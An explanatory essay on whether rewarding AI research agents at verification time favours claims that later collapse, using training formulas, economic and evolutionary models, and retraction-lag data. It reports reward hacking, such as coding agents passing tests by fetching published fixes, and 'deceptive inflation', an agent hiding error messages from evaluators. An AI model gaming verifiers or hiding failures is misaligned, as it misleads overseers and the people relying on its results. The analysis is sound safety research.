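# Rewarding AI research agents at a fixed check: do they learn to produce claims that later collapse?

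## How research agents are rewarded and what it means for a claim to collapse

A research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments or writes proofs, and reports the results with little human help. Most current agents combine a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write text and code, with tools such as a code interpreter or a literature search. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, count a system as a research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. The idea predates language models. About twenty years ago, the "Robot Scientist" project automated the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genomics. Newer agents attempt the whole process, from choosing a problem to writing the manuscript.

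Developers use scores to train and steer AI research agents, and institutions give credit for what the agents find. The scores and credit usually come soon after a result appears, once a test suite has run or a reviewer has approved it, but many wrong findings come to light only months or years later. An agent could therefore, in principle, be rewarded for claims that pass the check and fail afterwards. Whether this happens depends on what the score changes and on what anyone could have known about the claim when it was scored.

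### How an outcome reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring its attempts. An outcome reward scores the result of a piece of work, regardless of how the agent reached it. The verifier is whatever assigns that score, such as a test suite, a dataset the developers held out from training, a proof checker, another model acting as judge, or a human reviewer.

*ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual training loop. The program draws a question, and the model writes several answers. The verifier returns a reward of 1 for each answer it accepts and 0 for each it rejects. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. It repeats this over many questions.

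The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a well-known example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, its model wrote 16 answers. Fixed rules compared the final answer with a known solution, or ran the model's code against prepared test cases. A further reward of equal weight went to answers that marked off their reasoning in the required format, but nothing scored the reasoning itself. The program then turned each reward r into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

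A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers pass, ignoring the format reward. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. Over the whole run, the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

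Only the verifier's decision enters this formula. A correct answer and an incorrect one that the verifier accepts both get +1.73. If all 16 pass, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even if half of the answers are wrong. After the update, discovering that an accepted answer was wrong changes nothing unless somebody builds a way to feed that discovery back into training.

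Much therefore depends on the verifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists domains where a computer can check correctness: mathematics, program code, formal logic, factual questions with a database behind them, and games. An exact checker removes the errors of a learned judge, but an incorrect solution can still pass. DeepSeek kept learned judges out of its reasoning training because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

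Research rarely offers such a clean check. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) used the initial version of the language model being trained to grade each output against a rubric for that task, and brought in human experts for a study at the end. Even with a strict checker, it can be unclear what a rising score means. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model on feedback from Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and the model's reward rose quickly over roughly 200,000 calls to the checker. But the reward gave partial credit for code that compiled without verifying, so the rise showed that the model was getting better at satisfying the scoring pipeline, not necessarily at the tasks.

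### Training, search and credit

A score can have an effect in three places: training, search within a single run, and the credit that people and companies receive for publishing a result.

In search, the agent produces many candidates, scores them and keeps the best, without changing the underlying model. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), AlphaEvolve, an agent for discovering algorithms, generates many candidate programs, keeps the highest scorers and produces the next generation from them. This selection affects the current run's output, but the model doesn't carry any habit from it into the next run. Search can still favour fragile claims, even if the model has never been trained with rewards, because the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

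Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, used the same kind of score to guide a search for better ideas and to train the model that proposes them. Their system turns the model's research ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns a score. One task was to improve a method for training a small model to solve mathematics problems, scored by accuracy on a validation set. Search raised the best accuracy from a baseline of 48.0% to 69.4%. When the team instead used the score as a training reward, the average accuracy of the ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, but the accuracy of the best idea in each round did not improve.

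The model had learned to propose safer ideas. Ideas whose code failed to run scored zero, and ideas that came from longer reasoning failed more often. On another task, speeding up the training of a small language model, two simple modifications accounted for 51 of 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 by the end. The outcome reward pushed the model toward ideas that ran reliably, which is different from pushing it toward claims that later collapse. Search and training can't be compared cleanly here, because the team searched with Claude and GPT models but trained a smaller Qwen model. Still, the results show that evidence about a score's effect in one setting does not settle its effect in another.

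Credit and penalties for research apply to people. COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who post unchecked language-model output on arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science papers before peer review, now risk a year's suspension. That risk may well make an author more careful about what to submit, but it doesn't change the model unless a developer turns the episode into training data or a reward. Conversely, a company may gain from announcing a result too early even if its model has learned no bad habit.

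### Verification time and the kinds of collapse

Verification time is when the verifier's score sets the reward. For a mathematics answer with a known solution, it comes almost immediately. In Si and colleagues' language-model task, it came after a 25-minute training run. For a journal article, the natural counterpart is the editor's decision to accept.

Developers have a good reason to keep the wait for a check's result short. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and lists a check that takes only a few seconds as one of the conditions for verifiability. Fast checks allow many updates, each with a clear signal. Developers will therefore train most heavily on the tasks that are quickest to check, a selection effect that exists before any agent has done anything.

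Some designs move part of the check later. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests coding agents that build on their own earlier code, and at most steps the verifier also re-tests behaviour from earlier steps. An agent that breaks earlier behaviour while adding something new gets 0 for the new step, but its reward for the earlier step doesn't change.

A claim collapses when it passes its check but someone later discovers that it is wrong or does not hold where its authors said it did. The most visible form is retraction, in which a journal withdraws a paper. The time between publication and retraction is the retraction lag. Under COPE's updated guidelines, as described in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, editors should publish a notice as soon as possible once they are convinced that a paper is seriously flawed. Andrew Grey of the University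 of Auckland, who has identified many problematic papers, objects that the wording is too vague and that a notice can take many months to appear even after the decision.

Retraction is an imperfect sign of falsehood. The guidelines also recommend it when nobody can verify the authorship, when someone has manipulated the peer review, or when the authors concealed AI involvement. When a publisher retracts hundreds of papers at once, some of the authors may have had no part in the fraud. A retracted paper can therefore contain a true finding. Many wrong findings are also never retracted.

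Most other collapses leave no formal notice. A larger or better-controlled study may contradict the original, which stays in the literature. Another team may repeat an experiment and fail to get the same result, which casts doubt on the claim without showing which team erred. A claim may also hold for the data behind it but not for new data. Si and colleagues tested their best ideas only at small scale and note that these may bring no gain on larger models or other datasets. In mathematics, a reader may find a flaw in a proof. Writing the proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a computer checks every step, prevents this, but the formal statement may still not match the intended theorem.

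All of these depend on somebody checking the claim. The exposure rate is the share of wrong claims that people ever discover to be wrong, and nobody observes it directly. A field with few collapses may have few wrong claims or few people checking claims.

### Weak verifiers and early verifiers

A claim can pass its check and later collapse because the verifier was either weak or early. A weak verifier misses a fault that a better check could have caught at the time, while an early one misses a fault that only later evidence can reveal. If an examiner with unlimited patience and skill would have caught the fault using only the evidence that existed at verification time, the verifier was weak. Otherwise, it was early.

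Software tests show how a check can be weak. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes training coding agents on real bug reports, with a test suite as verifier. Some suites tested behaviour unrelated to the task, and others required the output to reproduce a typing error from the original code. The tests also checked only the final state of the code, so an agent could pass by fetching the published fix from the internet. These problems could be detected at the time, because the evidence was in the tests and in the record of the agent's actions. When the team filtered out bad tasks and monitored the agent's actions, the rate of such shortcut solutions fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three benchmarks, and the rate of clean solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

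Wei illustrates earliness with a new diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can claim in a few seconds that it is healthy, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. A reviewer on the day of the proposal could check the reasoning and the cited studies as carefully as possible and still not know whether the diet works.

We cannot tell from the date a claim collapsed which fault was responsible. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported that it had made dozens of inorganic compounds, and Ding and colleagues note that later scrutiny called into question how it had identified them. The doubts were about how measurements from the original experiments had been interpreted, so the verifier was weak from the start, even though the weakness took time to surface. Many apparent problems of timing may be like this, and in those cases a better initial check takes fewer resources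 than a long wait.

The distinction also limits what one can infer from reward hacking. An agent that copies a published fix exploits something present in its surroundings, and training can reinforce the trick as soon as it works. With an early verifier there may be nothing like that to exploit, since the agent may know no better than the reviewer which claims will fail. Even without any intention to deceive, training could still favour habits, such as trying many analyses and reporting the most striking, that produce claims which often pass the check and often collapse later. The strength of this effect depends on how much less work it takes to produce fragile claims than solid ones. One can calculate it with formal models under stated assumptions and partly measure it in runs of actual agents.

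### The validation bottleneck

These questions have become pressing because agents now produce results faster than people can check them. Google DeepMind calls this the validation bottleneck, since agents make ideas and candidate solutions easy to produce while testing them remains slow and expensive. The company builds such agents and has an interest in their reputation, but its examples illustrate the imbalance. The microbiologist José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. DeepMind's agent Co-Scientist, which had no access to their unpublished result, ranked the same hypothesis first among five within two days. In a search for drugs against liver fibrosis, Co-Scientist proposed three candidates, and only assays on live human liver cells showed that two of them worked.

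More computing power does not remove this delay. Even in an automated laboratory, cells need time to grow and reactions take time to complete. So the top-scoring candidates that AlphaEvolve finds in a field like materials science are only leads until somebody makes the material and measures it. Mathematical proofs don't involve this physical wait, but people must still absorb them, and Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's work on the proof-writing agent Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion".

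Peer review faces the same pressure. Imperial College London's *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* argues that AI can propose many more hypotheses than reviewers can comfortably handle. Submissions to arXiv give a rough idea of the scale. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and names AI tools as one driver of the growth. arXiv limited how much each author could submit from October 1, yet Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported 42,000 new papers that month. These figures include papers written without AI and don't measure how many papers are wrong, but they show how much more work there now is for the people who would find the errors.

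Those people often lack the material for a proper check. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% had the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small and covers mainly computational research, but without those records a reviewer cannot easily tell a sound result from the luckiest of many attempts.

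Better verifiers will help, though perhaps not for long. *The Verification Horizon* describes every verifier as a proxy for what people want, and argues that training widens the gap between the proxy and the goal as the model grows more capable. The Qwen Team conclude that no fixed reward function can stay effective and that developers must keep rebuilding the verifier alongside the agent. Their evidence comes from coding, where a rebuilt verifier can return results the same day. Checking a claim about a diet or a drug would still require waiting for patient outcomes.

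## Models of an agent paid before the truth is known

Suppose a research agent can work carefully or quickly. When it works carefully, it repeats experiments and looks for errors before reporting anything. It passes the check 30% of the time, and 5% of the claims that pass later collapse. When it works quickly, it reports the first promising result. It passes 50% of the time, but 60% of the claims that pass later collapse. These made-up figures show why the timing of a reward can matter and how large a later correction would have to be to change which method earns more reward.

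### Two methods and one check

Out of 1,000 attempts with each method, the careful method produces 300 passes, of which 15 collapse and 285 last. The quick method produces 500 passes, of which 300 collapse and 200 last. If the developer gives a reward of 1 for each pass, the quick method averages 0.50 per attempt and the careful method 0.30, although the careful method produces more lasting results (0.285 per attempt, compared with 0.20). A claim counts as lasting if nobody ever overturns it, even if it is wrong.

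Now suppose the developer takes back the full reward whenever a claim collapses before the accounts close, meaning the date after which nobody revises the reward. Let d be the share of collapses that people catch by then. The average rewards become:

careful: 0.30 − 0.015d

quick: 0.50 − 0.30d

The careful method earns more when 0.285d exceeds 0.20, so d must be above about 0.70. If half of the collapses were caught, the quick method would still earn more, at 0.35 compared with 0.29.

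A developer could also make the loss from a collapse larger than the original reward. If the loss is k times the reward, the careful method has the higher expected reward when k × d is above about 0.70. People then need to catch only about 35% of collapses if the loss is twice the reward, and about 7% if it is ten times the reward. A loss of half the reward is never enough, because d cannot be more than 1.

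The threshold is the quick method's extra passes divided by its extra collapses, here 0.20 / 0.285, or about 0.70. If the quick method passed 40% of the time, the threshold would fall to 0.44, and at 60% it would rise to 0.87. It goes above 1 when the quick method produces more results that last than the careful one does. Taking back rewards then never favours the careful method. To favour it, the developer would need some reason to treat a collapsed claim as worse than no claim.

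This calculation treats a reward that arrives years later as equal to one that arrives today. The section on escrowed credit covers how long a developer would have to hold a reward for 70% of collapses to surface, but economists have a general theory of when waiting is worthwhile.

### When to pay

In a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work whose quality the principal cannot see directly. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) works out when best to pay if the consequences of the work emerge gradually. In its model, the agent chooses once between a costly action that the principal wants and a cheaper one. The principal then observes signals over time and pays according to a schedule promised in advance. Payments cannot be negative, so the agent cannot lose more than the reward.

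The principal needs to know how strongly each possible history of signals points to the costly action. Hoffmann and colleagues measure this with a version of the likelihood ratio:

L = 1 − p_L / p_H

Here p_H is the probability of that history if the agent took the costly action, and p_L is its probability if the agent took the cheaper one. L is 0 if the two probabilities are equal. A positive L is evidence that the agent took the costly action, and a negative L is evidence that it took the cheaper one. L reaches 1 for a history that the cheaper action could never produce.

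In the worked example, the careful method is the costly action. A pass has L = 1 − 0.50/0.30 = −0.67, so passing the check is itself evidence that the agent used the quick method. Once every collapse has come to light, a claim that passed and still stands has L = 1 − 0.20/0.285 = +0.30, and a claim that passed and collapsed has L = 1 − 0.30/0.015 = −19. Between those two dates, the value depends on how many collapses people have caught:

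| Share of collapses caught (d) | Careful attempts that passed and still stand | Quick attempts that passed and still stand | L for a claim still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | −0.67 |
| 25% | 29.6% | 42.5% | −0.43 |
| 50% | 29.3% | 35.0% | −0.20 |
| 70% | 29.0% | 29.0% | 0.00 |
| 90% | 28.7% | 23.0% | +0.20 |
| 100% | 28.5% | 20.0% | +0.30 |

The sign changes at the same 70%. Before that point, if agents use both methods equally often, a claim that has not yet collapsed is more likely to have come from the quick method.

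Hoffmann and colleagues' 2019 working paper contains a similar case. A short-term action succeeds half the time at every date. A long-term action succeeds with probability 1 − ρ^t at date t, which for ρ = 2/3 means 33% at the first date and 56% at the second. An early success is therefore evidence of the short-term action (L = −0.5). The strongest evidence of the long-term action is a failure followed by a success (L of about +0.33). A principal who paid a bonus for early success would encourage the wrong action.

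More signals can never make the principal worse informed, because the principal can always ignore them. Let I(t) be the highest L that any history can reach by date t. It can rise over time but never fall, and a higher I(t) lets the principal motivate the agent with a smaller payment. Waiting also has a cost, because in the model the agent is more impatient than the principal. A payment that is years away has to be larger to be worth the same to the agent today. If Δr is the difference between their discount rates, the best date to pay is the one that maximises:

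e^(−Δr × t) × I(t)

At that date, I(t) is growing at exactly the rate Δr. If the principal waited longer, the proportional gain in information would be smaller than the cost of the delay. Suppose failures arrive at an average rate of one a year after careful work and two a year after careless work. Then I(t) = 1 − e^(−t), and the best date is 2.4 years away if the agent's discount rate is 10 percentage points higher than the principal's, or 1.1 years away if it is 50 points higher.

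This rule applies when the agent has poor alternatives, so the principal only has to worry about incentives. An agent with good alternatives must receive a certain total value to accept the job. The principal then chooses the cheapest timing that still provides enough information, which sometimes means an early payment to make the job worth taking and a late one tied to the late signals. If the agent also dislikes risk, the best contract spreads payments over more dates and sets a performance hurdle that rises over time.

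Even if an AI system is enough like an employee for the theory to apply, the principal must know how likely each history is under each action, and nobody has those figures for a new agent. The two-action model can also give odd advice, because it leaves out the option of failing on purpose. In the worked example, a failed check has L = +0.29, so a principal who had to pay immediately would do best to reward failure, which an agent could easily produce deliberately. A realistic scheme would pay only for passes, and waiting raises L for a pass from −0.67 to +0.30.

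### Evaluators who see only part of the work

The principal in this theory understands what each signal means. Much language model training depends on the judgement of human evaluators, who often lack that understanding. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training pushes the model toward outputs with high predicted scores. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what this process favours when the evaluators see only part of what happened.

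In their model, the evaluator sees some observations, forms a belief about what the agent did, and tends to prefer the work that is better on average under that belief. The standard training method assumes that the evaluator saw everything. It therefore ends up maximising how good the work looks. Let J be the average true value of the agent's work and J_obs its average apparent value. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates the work and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underrates it. Then:

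J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose training finds the policy that looks best, but it is not the truly best one. It has a higher J_obs than the truly best policy but a lower J, so either its E⁺ is higher or its E⁻ is lower. Lang and colleagues call a rise in E⁺ that comes with a higher J_obs *deceptive inflation*. They call a fall in E⁻ that comes with a lower J *overjustification*, because the agent gives up real value to make its good work visible. Their main theorem is that at least one of the two must occur if the same events always produce the same observations.

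A simple software task shows how inflation arises. An agent has to install two packages, and the evaluator sees only a log of the results. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log contains nothing about the second package, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. Suppose the evaluator values a visible error at −5, a hidden failure at −6 and a skipped step at 0. If the evaluator assigns probability p to a hidden failure, such a log seems worth −6p, which is better than −5 whenever p is below 0.83. Training would then favour hiding errors, although the evaluator rates a hidden failure worst. When Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of the task, the agent switched between hiding errors and installing openly exactly where the theory predicted.

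Overjustification appears when the evaluator is too suspicious. In another task, a successful installation prints no message by default. An evaluator who tends to assume that no message means the agent skipped the installation will prefer an agent that prints a long log, even if the evaluator would rather not read one.

Neither definition requires an intention to mislead. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, told Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the team deliberately left the agent's internal reasoning out of the definition of deceptive inflation. An agent meets the definition if it finds, by trial and error, behaviour that gives people worse beliefs and earns more reward. His example is a child who has to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the couch.

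Lang and colleagues do not model the delay before a claim collapses, but their framework can accommodate it. If a claim's later survival or collapse counts as part of what happened, J_obs depends on the reviewer's estimate, at verification time, of how likely each claim is to last. A reviewer who gives every pass the same credit will favour the quick method. But a reviewer who knows which method produced a claim, and how often that method's claims collapse, would value a careful pass at 0.95 and a quick one at 0.40. The careful method would then earn 0.285 per attempt and the quick one 0.20, without anyone waiting to see which claims last.

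Early payment therefore creates a bad incentive only to the extent that the reviewer cannot tell the methods apart or does not know their records. Lang and colleagues make the more general point that an ideal evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves would make no error on average, though they call this case unrealistic. For research agents, a record of past collapses could partly replace waiting. But someone has to wait to build that record, and it may be a poor guide to a model that developers have since retrained.

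More human comparisons do not always solve the problem. Lang and colleagues gave the training program a correct model of what the evaluator sees and believes. In four small tests where standard training failed, the adjusted version found the best policy in three, one of them by luck. It failed on the fourth, a version of the hidden-error task. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent hid error messages, so even unlimited comparisons cannot reveal how much the evaluator dislikes the hiding. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing in some costly evaluations in which people see everything. For claims whose truth becomes known only later, the equivalent is to follow some of them for years.

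### Selection without intent

Competition can spread poor methods even if nobody is trying to please an evaluator. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models 100 laboratories whose members never cheat. Each lab puts a level of effort, e, into avoiding false positives, which are results that appear to support a false hypothesis. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. Journals publish new results only if they are positive. At each step, one of the older labs closes and a new one opens, copying the methods of the most successful of ten randomly chosen labs, with occasional small random changes.

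The model links a lab's false positive rate, α, to its effort and to its power, W, the chance that it detects a true effect:

α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

The labs start with W = 0.8 and e = 75, which gives α = 5%. Only one in ten new hypotheses is true.

Effort falls because labs that put in less of it publish more, so their methods spread. A careful lab like this starts 0.625 studies per step and gets a positive result from 12.5% of them, so it publishes about 0.08 papers per step, of which 36% are false. A lab whose lower effort gives it a false positive rate of 20%, a pairing that Smaldino and McElreath also use, starts 0.765 studies per step and gets a positive result from 26% of them. It publishes about 0.20 papers per step, two and a half times as many, and 69% of them are false.

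The low-effort lab also publishes slightly more true findings, about 0.061 per step compared with the careful lab's 0.050, because it runs more studies. This is the case in which taking back rewards never works. If only false findings lose their reward, k × d would have to exceed about 1.1 for the careful lab to come out ahead on average. The worked example assumed that care produces more lasting results, which will not be true in every field.

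When Smaldino and McElreath ran the full model for a million steps, effort fell to its minimum and false findings came to dominate the literature. They then added replication, in which labs repeat published studies. If a replication failed, the original lab lost 100 times the value of the publication. Replications gradually rose from 1% of studies to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. When half of all studies had to be replications, effort declined more slowly but still reached its minimum.

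With k = 100, even a small chance of being caught can change the average result. But in this model the most successful labs found the new ones, and they need not be typical. Suppose many agents each make ten attempts, with the pass and collapse rates from the worked example, k = 100 and d = 5%. The quick method now loses 1.0 per attempt on average, and the careful one gains about 0.2. Yet 86% of the quick agents will get through all ten attempts without being caught, and these average about 4.9 passes, compared with 3.0 for the careful agents. Anyone who copies the top scorer will therefore usually copy a quick agent that was lucky not to be caught.

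As evidence that something like this happens in real science, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over five decades, even though methodologists kept asking for larger samples. The finding fits their explanation, but it would also fit a field in which researchers knowingly cut corners, and they suspect both are true. They also note that careers depend on more than the number of papers, which may be why plenty of good research survives.

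### From paid agents to trained models

An AI model differs from an employee with a discount rate or a laboratory looking for students. But the problem can arise without impatience, because the reward in ordinary training doesn't depend on whether a claim later collapses.

If half of a model's attempts use the careful method and half the quick one, with pass rates of 30% and 50%, the average reward is 0.40 and its standard deviation is 0.49. Under the group-based training used for DeepSeek-R1, quick attempts then have an average advantage of (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.49 = +0.20, and careful attempts have an average of −0.20. The update makes the quick method more common, regardless of how many of its claims later collapse.

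In Hoffmann and colleagues' theory, delaying pay is expensive because the agent is impatient. In AI training, the drawback of waiting is that the developer would have to delay improving the model until the evidence arrived. One could keep their formula and read Δr as the developer's loss from this delay. The two cases would still differ, because an employee can respond today to a promise of payment in five years, while a model can do so only if it already takes future rewards into account.

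Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how such habits spread. They show that reinforcement learning follows the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average level of a trait changes under natural selection. For a trait that can be read off the model's output, the equation is:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

T is the average level of the trait, s is how strongly a given output shows it, and ω is the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when outputs with the trait tend to become more likely. The equation holds whether or not the reward targets the trait.

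In a simplified case, the trait is use of the quick method, and each update changes probabilities in proportion to reward. If attempts are evenly split between the two methods at first, ω is 0.50/0.40 = 1.25 for quick attempts and 0.75 for careful ones. The covariance is 0.125, so the quick method's share rises from 50% to 62.5% in one round. After ten rounds, that share exceeds 99%, and the proportion of accepted claims that later collapse has risen from 39% to almost 60%. Real updates are smaller and less regular, but they move in the same direction.

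Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in later tests if the suggestions in training had been right at least half the time, but it did not pick up the habit if they had been right only 10% or 25% of the time. Although the check was exact, training reinforced a shortcut that failed once the suggestions became unreliable. The equation accounted closely for the change, but Soubki and colleagues note that it explains an update after the fact and doesn't forecast how a whole training run will go.

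Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a related way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Both approaches concern traits already present in some of the model's outputs. Training cannot reinforce the quick method if the model never tries it.

A habit learned on one kind of task may also spread to others. In *Training for Alignment*, Gao and Wolitzky (2026) contrast paying an agent with training one. In their model, a principal trains the agent to take certain actions in some situations. This shifts the agent's preferences, which then guide it in situations the training never covered. The principal often does best to over-correct in the trained situations so that enough of the change carries over. The model assumes the principal can prescribe the right action directly, which is easier than scoring results. Still, if preferences carry over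 in this way, good or bad habits from tasks with instant checks could shape how an agent works on questions that take years to settle.

Training could also produce reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and adapts to each check. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training would favour reward-seeking over behaviour that happens to score well. In the toy model, more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to prevail, even if it is rare at the start. A reward-seeking model would be closer to the economists' agent, since it might change its behaviour merely because it expected a delayed penalty.

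Evidence that ordinary training produces reward-seeking is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and found that later versions sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The simpler worry about habits applies whether or not training produces reward-seeking.

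How the score is used affects which earlier result applies. Group-based training responds to averages, so the 70% condition is a reasonable guide. A search that keeps only the highest scorers, as AlphaEvolve does, is closer to Smaldino and McElreath's labs, and rare penalties will often miss the attempts that scored high by luck. Rare penalties can also be a problem in training. With k = 100 and d = 1%, the condition k × d > 0.70 holds, but only 3 in every 1,000 quick attempts would receive the penalty, so a short training run might include almost none.

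### Where the prediction fails

The argument holds only if a quick method passes the check more often than a slower one and its claims collapse more often. If passing the check guarantees that a claim is true, no accepted claim can collapse, and rewarding the agent immediately does no harm. Formal proofs of correctly stated theorems come close to this, so an agent that finds them quickly is a better agent.

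The quick method may also pass the check less often. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) extended Smaldino and McElreath's model so that effort helps a lab choose better hypotheses as well as test them more strictly. In the simulations, a lab that made no effort picked hypotheses with a 1% chance of being true, and maximum effort raised this to 25%. Without replication, effort still rose over time and false positives stayed near the lowest level the methods allowed. Near that outcome, a lab that cut back on effort picked worse hypotheses but still tested them strictly enough to reject most of them, so it published less.

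The benefit came from having to work for good hypotheses. When Stewart and Plotkin gave every lab hypotheses with a 25% chance of being true, however little work it did, effort fell to the minimum again because careless labs no longer lost anything by skipping the work. This suggests that a research agent rewarded immediately still has a reason to think harder before it starts if badly chosen ideas usually fail the check, but not if almost any idea can pass with enough attempts at the analysis.

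Stewart and Plotkin also found that replication could help where more effort already produced better hypotheses. Labs that chose their own replication rate did little replication, but a fixed rate imposed as a policy made good science stable under a much wider range of conditions. Low-effort science also remained stable, because a low-effort lab that became slightly more careful published less than its neighbours, so small improvements died out before they could add up.

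## How long retracted papers stood before they were retracted

In the worked example, taking back rewards favoured the careful method only if people caught about 70% of collapses before the accounts closed. Nobody has such a figure for human science. But journals date their retraction notices, so we can at least measure how long retracted papers stood.

In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, Oppenlaender (2026) measured the time from publication to retraction for 46,087 retractions between 1997 and early 2026, using the Retraction Watch database, the most comprehensive public catalogue of retractions. The median ranged from 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society, to 1,568 days (4.3 years) at PLoS, an open-access publisher.

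| Publisher | Retractions | A quarter within (days) | Half within (days) | Three quarters within (days) | Mean (days) | Retractions per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 10,094 | 29 | 41 | 60 | 64 | 17.7 |
| ACM | 354 | 189 | 189 | 189 | 200 | 5.7 |
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 378 | 480 | 621 | 541 | 320.0 |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 139 | 558 | 1,368 | 1,100 | 4.0 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 264 | 643 | 1,400 | 1,081 | 9.1 |
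| IOS Press | 1,671 | 386 | 651 | 1,092 | 908 | 283.8 |
| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 266 | 758 | 1,267 | 982 | 6.5 |
| SAGE | 1,217 | 422 | 818 | 1,217 | 1,142 | 5.5 |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 409 | 940 | 1,938 | 1,465 | 6.2 |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 512 | 1,568 | 2,865 | 1,825 | 26.8 |

At every publisher, the mean time to retraction is higher than the median because a few papers stood for a very long time. Elsevier issued half of its retractions within 558 days of publication, but its mean is almost twice that, and its slowest retraction took more than 46 years.

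A single average for all of science is therefore not very informative. The average time to retraction is about 2.1 years when each publisher's mean is weighted by its number of retractions. Without IEEE and Hindawi, which together account for almost half of the retractions, it rises to 3.1 years.

### Batches and policies

ACM, a society for computing researchers, has the same figure, 189 days, in three columns of the table because 347 of its 354 retractions came in one quarter of 2021. That quarter, it retracted two sets of conference proceedings over compromised peer review. The figure is essentially the age of that one batch, so it is weak evidence of how long a faulty ACM paper usually stands.

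Most of Hindawi's retractions also came in batches. They spiked in 2022 and 2023 as investigators went through the output of paper mills, businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell them to researchers. In such a batch, the lag between publication and retraction depends mainly on when the publisher starts looking, so a fake paper published five years before the investigation has a longer lag than an equally fake one published a year before.

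Such clean-ups are still going on. According to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026), the Taylor & Francis journal *Bioengineered* retracted 119 papers in October 2026 over suspected paper-mill activity and other concerns. There had been public signs of trouble more than two years earlier, in 2024, when the company that runs Web of Science, a major index of journals, put the journal on hold. The company removed it from the index in May 2025.

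Another explanation for IEEE's short lag is that the publisher was actively looking for papers to retract, as it announced in 2019, and that 98% of its retractions are conference papers. Oppenlaender takes IEEE's record as proof that a publisher can retract quickly on a large scale. However, 9,526 of the retractions are tagged as having notices with little or no information, so outsiders can't tell how much checking preceded them. If a publisher can find faults within 41 days, it could perhaps have found many of them before publication. In the terms used earlier, that would make the original check weak rather than early.

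Publishers also have different thresholds for retraction. ACM describes its threshold as "extremely high" and issued its first retraction in 2020, although its digital library opened in 1997. It also keeps removed papers in a private archive, so some may be missing from the public record. SAGE often publishes an expression of concern, which warns readers of possible problems while an investigation continues. These notices make up 27% of its entries in the database, the highest share of the ten publishers. PLoS handles a wide mix of data problems and duplicated images, which may take longer to investigate one by one than a batch of obvious fakes.

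### Noticing a problem and acting on it

A retraction lag is the time until somebody notices a problem plus the time until the journal acts, but the database records only the total. *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026), a Chinese-language news story, reports that journals seldom disclose when they first learned of a problem and that the typical lag is about 2.4 years. Individual cases show that either period can be the longer one.

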